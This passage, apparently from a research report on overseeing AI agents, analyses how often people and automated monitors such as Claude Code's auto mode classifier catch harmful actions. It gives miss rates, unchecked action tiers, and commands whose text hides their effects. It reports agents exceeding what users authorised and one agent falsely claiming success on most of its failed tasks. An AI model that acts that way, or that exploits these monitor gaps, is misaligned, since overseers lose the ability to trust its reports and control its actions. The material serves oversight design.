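The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 41 seconds less with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the effect was −0.65 after the correction.

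| Outcome | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in missed errors, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

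Because only twelve people took part, these intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the time saving may not be real. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

The improvement in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The other published averages imply that people spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. The new display therefore didn't help this group catch more errors, though it did make them surer about the ones they missed.

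The green ticks on the checklist may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed it as met. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. Several participants also checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

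### Recognising the problem

In most of these experiments, people had access to the work, the authority to reject it and time to think, yet many still failed to see what was wrong. People recognised only four of the 43 silent defects they left in the code. They had the same difficulty whether they were approving a plan, watching a recording, answering an agent's request or inspecting a finished result. Under any of these forms of oversight, the main limit is often whether people can recognise a problem when they are shown it.

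It is less clear from the review studies how often people would be looking at the right moment, because participants had nothing else to do and the work stayed in front of them. In ordinary use, people may be distracted or react too late. Experiments that remove those difficulties will naturally find that recognition matters most. This objection applies less to Chen's study, which used live agents.

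Helping people recognize errors probably depends on directing them to the right evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could explain what a passed check has established and point out untested requirements. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping an agent's actions by the user's goals instead of listing them in time order, so the user can see when the agent departs from what they asked for. In its survey, users who thought a failure was plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it as less noticeable than users who had experienced it did. Both proposals still need testing, and the linked checklist shows that a clearer display can raise confidence without helping people find more errors.

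None of these experiments tested how people oversee rare failures over a full working day. Two-thirds of the coding tasks contained an error, half the answers in the last review study were wrong, and every shopping or video site in the dark-pattern study contained a trick. Most sessions lasted about an hour or less. People who meet a problem every few minutes have good reason to stay suspicious, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would miss a larger share of problems if problems were rare.

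None of the researchers reported how many defects people caught per hour, either. The published times imply that people resolved about three silent defects per hour spent on the tasks that contained one. But if only one task in a hundred had a silent defect, each task took eight minutes, and people still resolved 39% of the defects, they would resolve one about every 34 hours, even if their attention never slipped.

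The closest available figures concern how much work people have to review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two agent systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The method comes from *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding which of an agent's results to accept automatically and which to send to a person. If no human review has taken place, the framework has to assume its success rate, time and cost. It can then estimate how much review a reliability target would require under those assumptions, but not how many failures reviewers would catch.

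## How often should a person check, and on which actions?

When an agent rarely fails, a person who checks it every few minutes will spend most of that time finding nothing, but if they check only once a day, a failure may cause harm for hours before they notice it. Engineers have studied this trade-off for decades because they have to decide how often to test equipment that can break without anyone noticing.

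### The simplest inspection rule

Suppose an agent causes failures at an average rate of *r* per hour, each failure costs *h* for every hour until someone finds it, and each check costs *c*. If a person checks every *T* hours, the checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A failure can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the next check finds it, a result that the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. Failures therefore cost *r* × *h* × *T*/2 per hour, and the total is

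cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

best *T* = √(2*c* / *rh*)

Suppose a coding agent starts a slow failure once every 40 hours (*r* = 0.025), the failure costs $400 an hour until someone finds it, and each check costs $10 of a programmer's time. The best interval is √(20/10), or 1.41 hours. Checks and failures then cost about $7 an hour each, $14 in total. The total rises to about $41 an hour if checks happen every eight hours, nearly all of it from failures, or every 15 minutes, when nearly all of it comes from the checks themselves.

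Because of the square root, the interval changes more slowly than the failure rate. If a new version of the agent fails a quarter as often, the programmer should check half as often.

Computing has a similar rule, dating from 1974, for how often to save a long computation so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save. The best interval is √(2 × average time between failures × time needed to save). *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple derivation.

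*Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981), a report for the US nuclear regulator, applied the same reasoning to standby equipment that can't respond to an emergency while someone is testing it. In one example, the best interval between tests was 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours would make the equipment unavailable at most 10% more often.

The programmer can similarly choose any interval from about 55 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes and keep the overhead within 10% of the minimum. If the agent fails four times as often as the programmer thinks, the chosen interval will be twice as long as it should be, but the overhead will be only 25% above the minimum. A rough estimate of the failure rate is therefore enough to set a sensible interval.

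### What counts as the cost of a check

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a related rule for agents whose work is checked by software. In their model, an error stays hidden until the next check, and the agent then has to redo all its work since the previous check. Each error therefore wastes a whole interval of work instead of half, so the factor of two disappears from the formula. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts identified the best interval at every level of checking overhead they tried.

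They also find that if the effort of a check is strictly proportional to the amount of work it covers, the agent should check every step. The same reasoning applies to people. Reading a day's log takes roughly as long in ten sittings as in one, so reading time is no reason to check less often. Frequent checks take more effort because each time the person must leave other work and remember where the agent had got to.

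In the formula, *c* should therefore include only this fixed part. If a better display cut the time needed to get back into the task from six minutes to a minute and a half, the best interval between checks would halve.

### Checks that miss the failure

The basic rule assumes that every check finds any failure that has already begun. Suppose instead that a check finds it with probability *d*. The first check still comes after *T*/2 on average, but it takes an average of 1/*d* checks to find the failure, so there are 1/*d* − 1 further intervals to wait. The average delay is

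*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

If the programmer notices a failure only half the time at each check, the average delay rises from 0.5*T* to 1.5*T*. With the same costs as before, the best interval falls from 1.41 hours to 0.82, or about 49 minutes. Even at that interval, the total cost rises from about $14 an hour to $24.

Better checks would help more than extra ones here. If the programmer kept checking every 1.41 hours, the cost would be about $28 an hour, so choosing the best interval saves only about $4 an hour. A check that always found the failure would save another $10 an hour if it took no longer. It probably would take longer, but it could take much longer and still save money.

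*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for checks that take time and can miss failures. The simple formula is probably too optimistic about repeated checks, because it treats them as independent. A programmer who shares the agent's wrong assumption at ten o'clock will probably still share it at noon. If no reviewer could recognise the failure, *d* is zero and no number of checks will find it.

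### Harm that happens at once

The inspection rule is useful only when finding a failure sooner reduces the harm. A failure that does irreversible harm at once costs a fixed amount *H* however soon someone finds it, so the cost per hour becomes

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rH*

The second term no longer depends on *T*, so checking more often adds work without preventing any of the harm. These failures have to be stopped by a gate before the agent acts.

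A similar calculation can help to choose which actions the gate should hold. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a failure, *d* the chance that the approver recognises it, and *H* the harm it would do. Approval is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *H* > cost of the approval

Suppose an approval takes three minutes of a person's time, worth $5, and the approver recognises 70% of bad actions. If a bad deletion would cost $10,000, requiring approval is worthwhile when at least one deletion in 1,400 is bad. If a backup reduces the harm to $50, at least one in seven would have to be bad.

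An action's potential harm therefore matters at least as much as how suspicious it looks. A routine-looking command that deletes data from a live server may need a person's approval even if an odd command in a disposable test folder does not. The formula ignores harmless actions that the approver refuses by mistake. It also treats each request separately, whereas in Turan's model extra requests make a tired reviewer less reliable. Both omissions are reasons to hold somewhat fewer actions for approval than the formula suggests.

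### Should checks be evenly spaced?

Spacing checks evenly makes sense when conditions stay the same throughout a task. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds that even spacing then minimises the worst-case difficulty of tracing an outcome to a particular step, because it keeps the longest distance between a step and the next check as short as possible.

The time between checks should change with the risk of failure. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the number of checks per hour vary over time. By the simple rule, an agent that is four times as likely to fail while changing a database as while writing documentation should be checked twice as often during the database work.

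Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, argue for checking more often near the start. They consider an agent that doesn't fully know what the person wants. Each review brings it closer to the person's intention, but its errors grow while it works alone. They show that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the work proceeds.

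The uneven spacing comes from their assumption that later reviews take more effort, because there is more work to inspect. Suppose a project has a review after stage 8 and time for one earlier review. The error in each stage equals the number of stages since the last review, a review halves the errors it covers, and a review after stage *s* takes *s* units of effort. An earlier review halfway, after stage 4, leaves 10 units of error and takes 4 units of effort, a total of 14. Moving it to stage 3 raises the error to 10.5 but lowers the effort to 3, a total of 13.5. If a review took the same effort at any stage, halfway would be better.

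Luo and Ding tested the principle on agents writing literature reviews and building websites, and report that it held for both. It seems most useful for work like this, where an early misunderstanding affects everything that follows. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error came 18% of the way through. But a task whose riskiest step comes at the end, such as a deployment, needs a check there too.

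How often to check can also depend on how well the work is going. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test in which a software monitor inspected a coding agent at fixed intervals and gave it advice. The agent could solve 145 of the 300 programming tasks without the monitor. The best interval for those tasks differed from the best interval for the other 155, because frequent advice disrupted runs that were going well, while runs in trouble needed close supervision.

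A person usually doesn't know which kind of run they are looking at, but they could still check again soon after finding a problem and wait longer after several clean checks. This works less well if they often miss failures, because a clean check is then weak evidence that the work is sound.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct and redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model specifically for people checking AI agents. They first watched eight people use agents for five tasks each, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually followed the same cycle. They confirmed whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning. They then told the agent how to correct the mistake and waited for it to redo the remaining steps.

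In this cycle, a late check can take a long time to follow up because there are more steps to search and more work to redo. Checking early shortens the follow-up but takes time even when nothing is wrong. In the model, the best set of checks is the one that minimises the total expected time.

Let *V*(*i*) be the expected time needed to finish the task once the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

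confirm + *P*(no error by step *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The first term is the time for the check itself. If there is no error, the user continues from step *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, the user has to inspect *m* − *i* steps to find it, correct it and wait for the agent to redo everything from there. *V*(*i*) is the lowest expected time over all possible choices of *j*. The calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards, because each value depends on later ones.

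Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting or redoing one step takes one unit of time. They leave out the time to correct an error, since the user has to correct it no matter when the check comes.

After step 4, only one step remains, with a 15% chance of error. The expected time is *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4)), which gives 1.53 units. After step 3, the user could check at step 4, for an expected total of 3.06 units, or wait until the end, for 2.39. Waiting is better because an extra check takes more time than it is likely to save.

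Zhou and colleagues report a schedule that starts from a confirmed first step and has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Their printed formula supports going straight from step 3 to the end, but it doesn't support the check at step 3. From step 2, it gives 3.72 units with that check and 3.22 if the user waits until the end. The example is therefore a better guide to the method than to the exact schedule.

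### How well did the schedule work?

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people and a simulated agent that did online shopping, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and under the model's assumptions the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right. Each person tried both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end.

The model's schedule reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred it to the single check. The schedule helped most when the error came early, reducing the time by about 29%. It reduced the time by about 2% for errors in the middle, and for late errors the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

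These times include waiting for the agent, which took up 78% of the average task. People spent more time confirming under the model's schedule, but less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo work. The 13.54% saving is therefore partly a saving in waiting time. Someone who does other work while the agent runs might gain less, especially since each extra check would interrupt that work.

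The experiment also compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so it can't show whether people would do better by watching continuously or approving every step. In separate simulations by Zhou and colleagues, checks placed at random did almost as well as the planned schedule when the average number of checks was right. Getting the overall frequency about right therefore seems to matter more than choosing the exact moments, which helps people who can't estimate the reliability of each step.

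The model assumes that the user judges each check correctly and that confirming one step proves all the earlier ones right. Real users are less reliable. In the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and Dissanayake's participants resolved only 39% of silent defects in code. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look carefully.

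A more serious limitation is that the model accounts only for time, as if the agent could always redo a bad step. When each of 16 steps is 99% reliable, the model's optimal schedule is a single check at the end. That is reasonable for editing a photograph, but not if one of the steps deletes customer records. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. Until the model includes them, someone using it would need to set those checks first and use the model to schedule only the others.

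### One working day under different arrangements

This example compares the arrangements using hypothetical numbers. An agent takes 400 actions in an eight-hour day, and four of them are failures. Two of the failures do irreversible harm immediately, and two do harm that builds up slowly.

A person who watches all day stops half the slow failures and a tenth of the instant ones. A person who approves every action spends 15 seconds on each and recognises 30% of both kinds of failure. A risk gate sends the person only 20 actions, and they spend three minutes on each. The gate flags 80% of the instant failures, and the person recognises 70% of those. The gate misses all the slow failures because no single action in them looks dangerous. A person who does four five-minute reviews spread over the day finds 60% of the slow failures in time.

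| Arrangement | Hours of attention | Instant failures caught | Slow failures caught | Total caught | Catches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching throughout | 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Approving every action | 1.67 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Risk gate | 1 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Risk gate and four reviews | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.2 | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| The same, with a gate that flags only 20% | 1.33 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 1.48 | 1.11 |

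Watching catches the fewest failures per hour, and greater skill could not change that. Even a perfect watcher would catch only four failures in eight hours, or 0.5 an hour. Someone who approves every action catches more per hour than that, even while missing most of the failures. But a watcher who stopped more than 58% of the failures would catch more in total than the gate and reviews together. If a single missed failure could be disastrous, watching might be worth the extra hours.

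The four reviews alone have the highest rate, 3.6 catches an hour, because they take only 20 minutes. An employer who looked only at this rate might therefore drop the gate, which would let both instant failures through every day.

The result also depends heavily on how many instant failures the gate flags. If it flags only 20% of them, the person spends the same hour on approvals but catches only 0.28 instant failures. The combination still catches 1.11 failures an hour, compared with 0.72 for approving everything, but it catches fewer than half as many instant failures. If an instant failure does ten times as much harm as a slow one, approving everything prevents more harm, both in total and per hour. The gate would have to flag about 43% of instant failures for the person to catch as many as they would by approving everything. An employer should therefore test a gate on known dangerous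 actions before relying on it.

Four reviews a day may not be the best number either. This agent starts a slow failure every four hours on average, ten times as often as the one in the first example. If each failure cost $400 an hour and each review cost $10, the inspection rule would require a review at least every half hour. Four a day would be enough only if slow failures cost much less.

### Sharing one person among several agents

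A watcher could stop more failures per hour by covering several agents at once. Suppose one person watches eight agents like the one above, and dividing their attention halves their chance of stopping each failure. They stop 4.8 failures in eight hours, or 0.6 an hour, which is four times the rate for a single agent. But the eight agents produce 32 failures, so about 27 get through, compared with about 22 if each agent had its own watcher.

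Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate, which they call fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is roughly how long the person then spends on it. The formula is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

An agent that can work for 25 minutes before needing five minutes of attention has a fan-out of (25 + 5)/5 = 6, which suggests that one person could oversee about six such agents. The gate and reviews in the example also take up a sixth of the day, so they lead to the same estimate.

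Six is a maximum rather than a recommendation, because it leaves the person with no spare time, and whenever two agents need attention at the same time, one has to wait. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. If returning to an agent takes eight minutes instead of five, fan-out falls from six to about four.

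Interaction effort is also hard to observe because much of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, then calculate the effort from those figures.

Neglect time is harder to judge for an AI agent than for the simple robot that Olsen and Goodrich describe, which stops when it hits an obstacle. An agent can keep producing plausible work long after misunderstanding the task. Their robots have a milder version of this problem, because a robot can move steadily closer to its target while heading into a dead end. An employer who measured neglect time by how long an agent keeps working would overestimate how many agents a person can safely oversee.

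*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can review. It warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets through. The number of agents a person keeps busy is therefore poor evidence of how well that person oversees them.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies how agents with questions should share one person's attention. Answering one question delays every other waiting task, so the total delay a question causes depends on what else is in the queue. Adding a task can even reverse the order in which the person should answer two others. Agents that decide separately when to ask can't account for this, so the paper recommends coordinating their questions centrally.

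It also recommends letting agents continue with other work after they ask a question, and letting them withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. An agent waiting to hear which branches to delete could keep running tests. But withdrawing a question makes more sense when the agent needs information than when it needs permission. An agent that has asked to delete remote branches shouldn't be able to withdraw the request and go ahead because it has decided the deletion is safe.

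### Looking more often at what changes faster

A person who oversees several agents also has to decide how to divide their attention among them. In the 1960s, John Senders applied a rule from signal theory to a similar problem, in which a person watches several dials. To follow a signal whose fastest regular variation repeats *W* times a second, an observer has to look at least 2*W* times a second. For example, if an agent's spending can rise and fall over an hour, someone has to check it at least twice an hour.

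The results of Senders' first experiment fit the rule closely. Five students watched four dials, and the rate at which they looked at each one rose by 2.44 glances a second for each unit of *W*. With six dials, other participants still looked more often at the faster ones, but the rate rose by only 0.61 glances a second per unit. The fitted line implies that they looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the rule required, and at the fastest about half as often.

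In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and found almost the same pattern. Participants had to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked limit, and they caught only about half the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%. Something that rarely changes may therefore be easy to miss when it does, even though people look at it more often than the rule requires.

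People were also two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), a later replication, found that where people looked depended on both how fast a dial changed and how much it stood out. It recommends making the most important elements of a display stand out.

A display for someone overseeing agents might highlight an agent when it nears its budget or gains access to a live server. Highlighting agents by activity alone could be misleading, because an agent running hundreds of harmless tests would attract more attention than one taking a few steps toward deleting a database. Where an agent appears on the screen may matter too, since Eisma and colleagues found that people caught slightly more threshold crossings when the fastest dials were near the middle.

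The rule works better for gradual changes, such as spending or the number of files changed, than for single commands. A one-second deletion can start and finish between two checks, with no gradual rise for the person to notice.

### What random audits can find

Instead of checking at set times, a person can inspect a random sample of the agent's actions. If 2% of actions are bad, the chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one is

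1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

An auditor who reads only 50 actions has a good chance of encountering a bad one. If the auditor recognises only 60% of bad actions, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 45%.

Auditing a random sample of an agent's actions does little to stop individual failures. If 200 of 10,000 actions are bad, a sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, leaving the other 199 unseen. The auditor usually reads the sample after the actions have run, so even the bad action they find may already have done its harm.

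Random audits are more useful for estimating how often an agent fails, which is an input to the inspection rule. But even if the auditor would recognise every bad action, finding none in a sample of 50 is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Very rare failures require much larger samples. If one action in 2,000 is bad, the auditor would need to read about 6,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one.

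This makes it hard for an audit to reveal what a good risk gate is missing. In the worked example, the gate lets through 380 actions a day, of which an average of 0.4 are instant failures. Someone who read a random 50 of those actions every day would find an instant failure about once every 19 days. Planting known dangerous actions in a test environment would show much sooner whether the gate flags them, but only for the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant.

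## Can software watch continuously so that people are called in rarely?

Software doesn't get bored, so it can examine every action an agent takes for as long as the agent runs. An automated monitor, often another AI model, lets most actions through and blocks or flags the rest. The agent may then have to find another way, or the monitor may escalate the action to a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes monitoring that triggers either automated safeguards or human review.

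The person's role in this arrangement is similar to checkpoint approval, except that software chooses the checkpoints while the agent works. The monitor's errors largely determine how much time the person saves and how many failures go uncaught.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic built auto mode to reduce approval fatigue. It sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run without a check. They include actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and narrow actions the user has already allowed. Auto mode sets aside broader permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check.

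The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which also run without a check because version control lets the user review and undo them. The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A classifier must approve these before they run.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions favour blocking when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Neither stage sees the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Withholding these also removes useful evidence. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular one, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked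 up the job or guessed.

In the running example, auto mode should stop the agent from deleting the remote branches, because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive. The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way.

Auto mode hands over to the person after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is working unattended, auto mode ends the run instead. At the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions before twenty were blocked by mistake, so a handover usually means that the agent keeps trying things it shouldn't or that the rules don't suit the work.

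But the rule doesn't help with a harmful action that the classifier allows. Suppose an agent tries three versions of the same harmful command, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. At least one version would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to give similar commands the same label.

### How often the classifier is wrong

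Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary work by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
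| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

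In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### What the flags would cost a reviewer

In auto mode most blocks go back to the agent, but another system might send every flag to a human reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the classifier checks every action with the error rates above. Suppose also that the reviewer spends three minutes on each flag and recognises every harmful action they see.

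| What the person reviews | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share of flags that are real | Hours of review | Harmful actions found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Flags from the first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% | 43 | 0.2 |

Sending the person every first-stage flag would catch about one more harmful action and take 40 more hours. Over a 40-hour week, the person would get about 21 flags an hour, more than the guidance for industrial alarms allows. The person could instead spend fifteen seconds on each of the 10,000 actions in about the same time.

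Even with both stages, five out of six flags are false because the base rate is low. That could make a reviewer careless, so the 8.3 catches are a best case.

### Does the classifier catch more than people do?

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it had no measured human miss rate to compare with the 17%. It acknowledged that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

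The published totals show how far the two overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

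The study also provides the best evidence so far that people who oversee agents develop approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. They knew this was an evaluation but not what it measured. Nobody has published a miss rate for careful people approving actions on their own projects, so it is still unknown whether auto mode does better than they do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

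Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may use different modes for different work. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage.

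The classifier has improved since its launch. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement doesn't come only from fixing known examples.

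### Vague requests and hidden effects

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the permission gate*, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, including branch clean-ups. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (115 of 142).

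The figures imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier, presumably because they were in the tiers that run without a check. An agent can do real damage by editing files inside a project, and version control helps only if someone notices the damage. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it. The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work, but people do give agents vague instructions like these.

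A command's text also doesn't always show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files before rebuilding a program. The command runs instructions stored in the project, which delete only the build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. A person or classifier judging by the command's text can't tell the two cases apart.

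Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox first, then gives an AI model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks that hid harmful code in a tool, each paired with an identical task whose tool was harmless. Inside Claude Code, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's design and 7% with Caper. The test of auto mode's design used a substitute AI model as the classifier, so the 63% figure may not match Anthropic's own version. On a broader set of tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

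Seeing the effects also reduced false alarms. The model blocked 62% of the harmless tasks when it read the whole conversation but had no report of effects, and 1% when it had the report. People would probably benefit from such a report too, although the study didn't test them. A trial run can't help with effects that leave the sandbox, such as an email or a deployment to live servers, because they can't be undone.

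A monitor that judges single actions well doesn't always make a whole task safer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found that the best monitor they tested classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly. But when it supervised an agent on 45 tasks with hidden risks, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

### Alarms for runs that are going wrong

A monitor that judges actions one at a time may miss a slow failure in which each action looks harmless. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored the whole run instead. Their agent attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer and failed 71. It ended 64 of those failed attempts by claiming success, so its own report was little use as a warning.

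CURA looks for signs of struggle, such as phrases like "going in circles", screens that keep coming back and steps that take unusually long. It combines them into a score *S* for each step and keeps a running total:

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + *S* − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 at the main setting. A step with a score of 6 adds 5.5 to *W*, but eleven steps with a score of zero cancel that increase. If every step scores 1.5, *W* rises by one each time and the alarm sounds at step 17. The alarm therefore responds more to persistently raised scores than to a single high one.

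Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, to keep false alarms below a chosen limit.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failures flagged | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, the alarm flagged 30 failures and 19 successes, so about 61% of alarms were correct. The share was that high partly because the agent failed a fifth of its tasks. If it had failed one in a hundred, only about 6% of alarms would be correct.

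Kumar and colleagues also tested whether intervening after an alarm could help a failing task succeed. When an alarm sounded, a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 5, rather than a person, reviewed the task, the plan and the latest steps. It then sent a correction or made the agent plan again. In reruns of 70 failed tasks, the alarm triggered a review in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Some of these might have succeeded anyway, since an agent can act differently each time it runs, and the researchers consider 13 changed outcomes consistent with ordinary variation.

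The rescue test used the loosest of the three settings, which also flagged 46 of the 290 runs that had originally succeeded. Eight of these failed when the researchers reran them with the reviewer, so the net gain was 15 tasks. A person who reviewed as well as the model would have had to examine 84 runs to achieve that gain.

The alarm worked best on tasks that involved several programs, where it caught 61% of failures at the middle setting. It caught no failures on tasks involving documents or the media player, which tended to end quickly with a confident wrong claim. The fruit-fly analysis that used only one fly probably wouldn't have triggered the alarm either, because the run may have shown no sign of struggle.

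### Sending only doubtful results to a person

*READY or Not* presents a framework for choosing which of an agent's results need review. It tested the framework on questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to state how confident it was in each answer, and any answer with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

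If the agent's answers go through unreviewed in a share *c* of cases and are right with probability *a*, and reviewers are right with probability *h*, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The two systems mentioned earlier, which were nearly equal in accuracy but needed different amounts of review, ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. To meet the 76% reliability target, the GPT-5.4 system had to send 147 of the 375 final test cases to a person, and the Sonnet 5 system had to send 111.

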